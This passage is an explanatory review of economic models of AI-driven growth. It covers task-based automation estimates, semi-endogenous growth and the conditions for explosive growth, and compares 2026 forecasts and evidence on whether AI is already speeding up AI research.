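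Raising σ between tasks from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the minimum loss from 57% to 134%. A loss above 100% means TFP would have fallen without further automation. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate weakens the result far more. The baseline rises to 1.1%, nearly all of TFP growth, and machines need to have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than workers. The draft gives no figure for lost growth in this case, but the formula implies a minimum of only a few per cent. The conclusion that automation drove most past growth therefore depends on ChatGPT not having overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two.

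The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti found that the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the baseline. In March, they put the minimum across sectors at 3 points, measured against workers' improvement alone. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation, though this may refer to all growth rather than TFP growth alone. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version on 23 November 2026, so the March figure of 87% may have changed.

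### The limit on gains from perfect machines

Weak links also limit what AI could add by doing some tasks perfectly. Jones and Tonetti derive this limit by dividing all tasks into those that AI takes over, with output X, and the rest, with output Z:

Y^ρ = aX^ρ + (1 − a)Z^ρ

Here a is a weight, and ρ is negative because σ between tasks is below 1. If X tasks earn a given share of GDP today, the second term on the right must equal (1 − share) × Y^ρ. Now let AI become infinitely productive at the X tasks. X^ρ falls to zero, because ρ is negative, and only the second term remains. The new output therefore satisfies

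new Y^ρ = (1 − share) × old Y^ρ

and raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for one third, which is half of everything workers earn. The first two columns of gains below come from their formula, and the last two come from an extension of it.

| σ between tasks | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Displaced workers also move to other tasks | Capital also catches up |
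|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +48% | +169% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% | +100% | +300% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% | +368% | +1,500% |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by only 19% (18% in the March draft). At a σ of 0.75, it more than triples GDP, and the gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

The evidence does not settle which value is right. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because a review of many studies found an average σ of 0.3 between capital and labour. They argue that σ between tasks should be no higher, since firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. But they cite other estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for capital and labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range that extends to 0.87. If σ between capital and labour were that high, σ between tasks could be 0.75.

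Jones and Tonetti also point to computers' share of income in US private business, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. This suggests that σ is below 1 but does not show how far below.

The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers would produce in other jobs. If cognitive workers are half the workforce and become as productive in the remaining jobs as the people already doing them, labour for those jobs doubles. GDP would then rise by 48% even at a σ of 0.3. If saving later restored the old capital–output ratio, the gain would reach 169%. Equal productivity is an optimistic assumption, because many programmers would make poor electricians or nurses, at least at first. But these figures show that automating cognitive work could eventually add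 more than 19% to GDP.

All of these gains are level effects. Jones and Tonetti show that if machines could never do the last 5% of tasks, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They suggest that, for at least several decades, such tasks might include rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

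## Automating research and the dispute over explosive growth

The models so far take the rate of technical progress as given. But technology comes from research, and machines might also take over research tasks. Growth forecasts differ enormously depending on what happens then. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a range in which Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2% over ten years, while others think world output could grow by more than 30% every year.

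### Ideas that get harder to find

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published what became a standard model of growth through research. Its central equation is

growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

Here A is TFP, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. λ measures the returns to research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, for instance because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

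Growth is steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × n

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers and, in the long run, of the population. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research produces the growth, but lasting growth needs ever more research input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/β is about 1/3 for the US economy. At that value, every doubling of A means that an economy needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

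Erdil and Besiroglu favour this theory partly because it fits the distant past. While food supply limited population, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. Growth stopped accelerating in the 20th century, when population growth slowed in richer countries. They concede that the early data are disputed and that some economists see institutions as more fundamental. If the theory is right, though, AI could restart this loop, with rising output used to build more computers rather than support more people.

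### When machines do the research

Suppose machines replace researchers but production still depends on people, so that output is proportional to AL. Capital grows with output, so the amount of research that machines do is also proportional to AL. Putting AL in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(λ−β)

Once research is automated, better technology lets us build more machines to do research, but it also makes the next idea harder to find. The first effect is stronger if λ is greater than β. With λ/β at 1/3, the second is stronger, and Trammell and Korinek calculate that automating research would raise long-run growth in technology only from n/3 to n/2. With a constant population, growth would still fall toward zero.

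A boom from automating research might take a long time to fade. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips had doubled about every ten months for six years, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. A research boom of this size could also speed up the development of machines that automate production, in which case the boom would not have to end.

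### Two types of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in the AK model with steadily improving machines. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity.

The simplest equation that produces a singularity is

growth rate of A = c × A^φ, with φ greater than 0

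In the automated-research model above, φ is λ − β. If φ is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever technology doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Starting from growth of 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third just over six, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. In general, the singularity arrives after 1/(φ × initial growth rate) years.

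Growth in this example is only 10% a year in year 40 and does not pass 30% until year 47, so an economy on such a path could look fairly ordinary for decades. Real output cannot become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before year 50, but it cannot be used to predict when.

### The condition for an explosion

Production uses capital as well as labour, which strengthens the loop. Let output be Y = A K^α L^(1−α), with a constant population. In the long run capital is proportional to output, so K is proportional to A K^α and therefore to A^(1/(1−α)). If machines do all the research, the growth rate of A is proportional to K^λ / A^β, which becomes

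growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth explodes if the exponent is positive, or

λ/(1−α) > β

This is equivalent to α > 1 − λ/β. With λ/β at 1/3, automating research does not cause explosive growth by itself, but it does if the capital share also rises above about two thirds. The next table shows long-run growth in income per person when the population grows by 1% a year.

| Capital share (α) | People do the research | Machines do the research |
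|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1/2 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 1.1% | Explosive |

Full automation of production raises α to 1, and any positive λ is then enough for explosive growth. Even if natural resources account for 5% of income, α is 0.95 and growth is still explosive, at least until resources become so scarce that their share of income is much larger.

Aghion and colleagues show that a singularity is possible even when machines do only part of the research, provided that research and production both follow the Cobb–Douglas formula. Their original proof contained an error, which Trammell corrected. If machines do half of the research, the effective λ halves and the threshold for α rises to five sixths.

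However, the Cobb–Douglas formula is a favorable case for explosive growth. If research tasks are weak links, meaning that the least productive ones limit overall progress, automating a fixed fraction of them raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Faster growth then requires machines to keep taking over more tasks.

### Why software might be different

The steady-growth equation can also be used to estimate λ/β, by dividing the rate of technological improvement by the growth rate of research effort. The ratio varies widely between industries. Semiconductor efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months while the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast, which implies a λ/β of about 5. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which found that the computation needed for many AI capabilities had roughly halved each year. The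 number of AI researchers had grown a little more slowly than that, so λ/β appears to be above 1.

A value of λ/β above 1 matters because the feedback loop in software can run without growth in the wider economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then produce better algorithms. Software quality directly multiplies research effort, so in the simplest model progress explodes whenever λ/β exceeds 1, even with a fixed number of chips.

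But counting researchers may leave out much of the effort, because AI research also uses computing power for experiments. If that computing power grew faster than software improved, the true ratio could be below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies limits on computing power and training data that could slow the feedback loop.

The effect of parallel work is also hard to estimate, because historical data identify only the ratio of λ to β, so different values of λ can fit the same history. If the ratio is 1.2 and software efficiency initially doubles every year, the formula above puts the singularity about nine years away when λ is 1. If λ is 0.1, because additional researchers mostly wait for one another, it is 87 years away.

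*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is research output per unit of computing power on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that it can do, so efficiency could rise a thousandfold without any gain in capability.

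Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may also depend on information from real economic activity, such as what people learn on the job. Because that information grows with output, not with software, the stricter economy-wide condition would apply again. Firms might also invest less in research if rivals made each invention obsolete almost immediately.

Other considerations make an explosion more likely. Developers can copy their best AI researcher, whereas expanding a human research workforce means hiring less able people. After correcting for this decline in ability, Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate an economy-wide λ/β of about 3/5. That would lower the threshold for α from two thirds to 0.4, slightly below the capital share of 0.42 that Jones and Tonetti report for US private business in 2023. A modest change in this poorly measured ratio can therefore reverse the conclusion about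 automating research alone.

*Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough, judgement-based odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress: about 50% for software improvements alone, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

### Three models from 2026

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the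 result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti extend their task model into the future and find much slower growth. In the model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They set λ/β at 1/3 and keep σ between tasks at 0.3. In the March 2026 draft, if machines keep improving as they have in US private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.

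A second calibration assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040, and leads to infinite income shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a single number. If the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, growth explodes only if this number exceeds 1. It is 0.95 in the first calibration and 2.06 in the second. Because 0.95 is so close to the threshold, the first calibration is better evidence for a slow start than for growth never exploding.

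Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, look no further than 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published their paper in September. They compare three scenarios without attaching probabilities to them:

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% |
| Substantial | +8.3% |
| Extreme | +32% |

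In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher.

The 15% is a large level effect that occurs over a few years, and almost none of this growth comes from research. Faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back and better ideas have little time to accumulate. The model also leaves out some of the feedback from research to further automation, so it cannot produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues accept that the model's research effects are probably too low.

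Korinek is also an author of the six-year singularity paper, and Charles Jones is an author of the one in which growth reaches 2.5%. The papers' assumptions explain their different results better than a division into optimists and sceptics does.

| Model | How automation proceeds | Feedback from research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Software research fully automated from the start, other sectors 5% | Strong, across sectors | Singularity within six years |
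| Jones and Tonetti | Emerges from the model, at the same pace in research and production | Present, but slowed by weak links | 2.5% growth by 2075, or infinite income before 2060 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Set by scenario, cognitive work only | Mostly left out | Up to 15% growth by 2030 |

The most important difference is whether AI research can be automated well before the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti use a single automation process for goods and ideas, so research cannot become fully automated while building and nursing still need people. Davidson and colleagues start from that situation, so their six years begin only once AI can do software research without people.

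### The case against explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?* (June 2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human work. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate, sustained for at least a decade. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, gave it a 10% to 20% chance.

Clancy doubts that growth will become explosive, partly because US growth stayed close to 2% a year even as electricity, industrial chemistry and computers transformed the economy. Clancy explains this steadiness with a simple model of invention. If machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, people are freed to work on the rest, but if every task also becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth remains steady. In this model, growth speeds up only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

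Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to prevent explosive growth. Crops need time to grow and diseases need time to progress. Some jobs leave no data for a machine to learn from. Drug trials, building permits and professional licences slow the adoption of new methods. Some of the additional intelligence would also go into contests that add nothing overall, such as rival advertising campaigns. No single obstacle has to stop growth for the argument to hold, because Baumol's cost disease would make the industries that escape these obstacles shrink as a share of the economy.

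Besiroglu replies that an economy able to put a thousand times more effort into research would find ways around such delays. Engineers could test a hundred rockets at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. Investors would put their money into removing whatever was holding growth back. Clancy considers these replies speculative and points out that the incentive to automate bottlenecks has existed for a century without speeding up growth.

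Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if some tasks always needed people. If 10% of tasks still needed people, σ between tasks were 0.5 and AI did unlimited amounts of everything else, output would rise a hundredfold once workers had moved to the remaining tasks. If that rise took 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year. With σ at 0.3, output would rise about 27-fold. But they acknowledge that AI's contribution would not be unlimited. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

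Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Restrictions would have to last for decades across much of the world, while the cost of training AI kept falling and the rewards for evading the rules grew. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread arms control has slowed but not stopped. Their main historical example is England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home from the 1780s to the 1840s, which failed because people smuggled out machines and blueprints. The example shows that a technology is hard to contain, but a country that has the technology may still restrict its use. Medical licensing and building rules, for instance, have lasted for generations despite their cost.

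Adoption could be slow even without new laws. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, notes that electricity took about 50 years to replace steam power and that automatic telephone exchanges took almost a century to replace manual ones. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years would only slightly reduce growth in their model, but a 50-year delay would reduce it much more. Besiroglu expects AI to spread faster because a system that can do everything a worker does requires fewer changes to the workplace.

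Clancy's most general objection is that economists' models rely on simplifications that are harmless when growth is near 2%, and nobody knows which of them would matter at 20%. Besiroglu answers that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again in the Industrial Revolution, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year. But those economies were catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

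Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warn against high confidence in that figure. In the debate, Besiroglu gives an 80% chance of sufficiently capable AI this century and a 65% chance of explosive growth if it arrives, which multiply to a similar 52%. He and Clancy disagree mostly about what such AI would do to the economy.

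### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Trammell and Korinek point out that ordinary economic data would give little warning of a growth explosion that began in research. Earlier evidence would have to come from the AI companies, and that evidence is mixed.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

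In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. But in an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

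Even if progress doubled in pace, that would not show that λ/β is above 1, because AI companies have been adding computing power as well as better AI researchers, and either could be the cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration more strictly, as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Neither company's figures were produced under those conditions.
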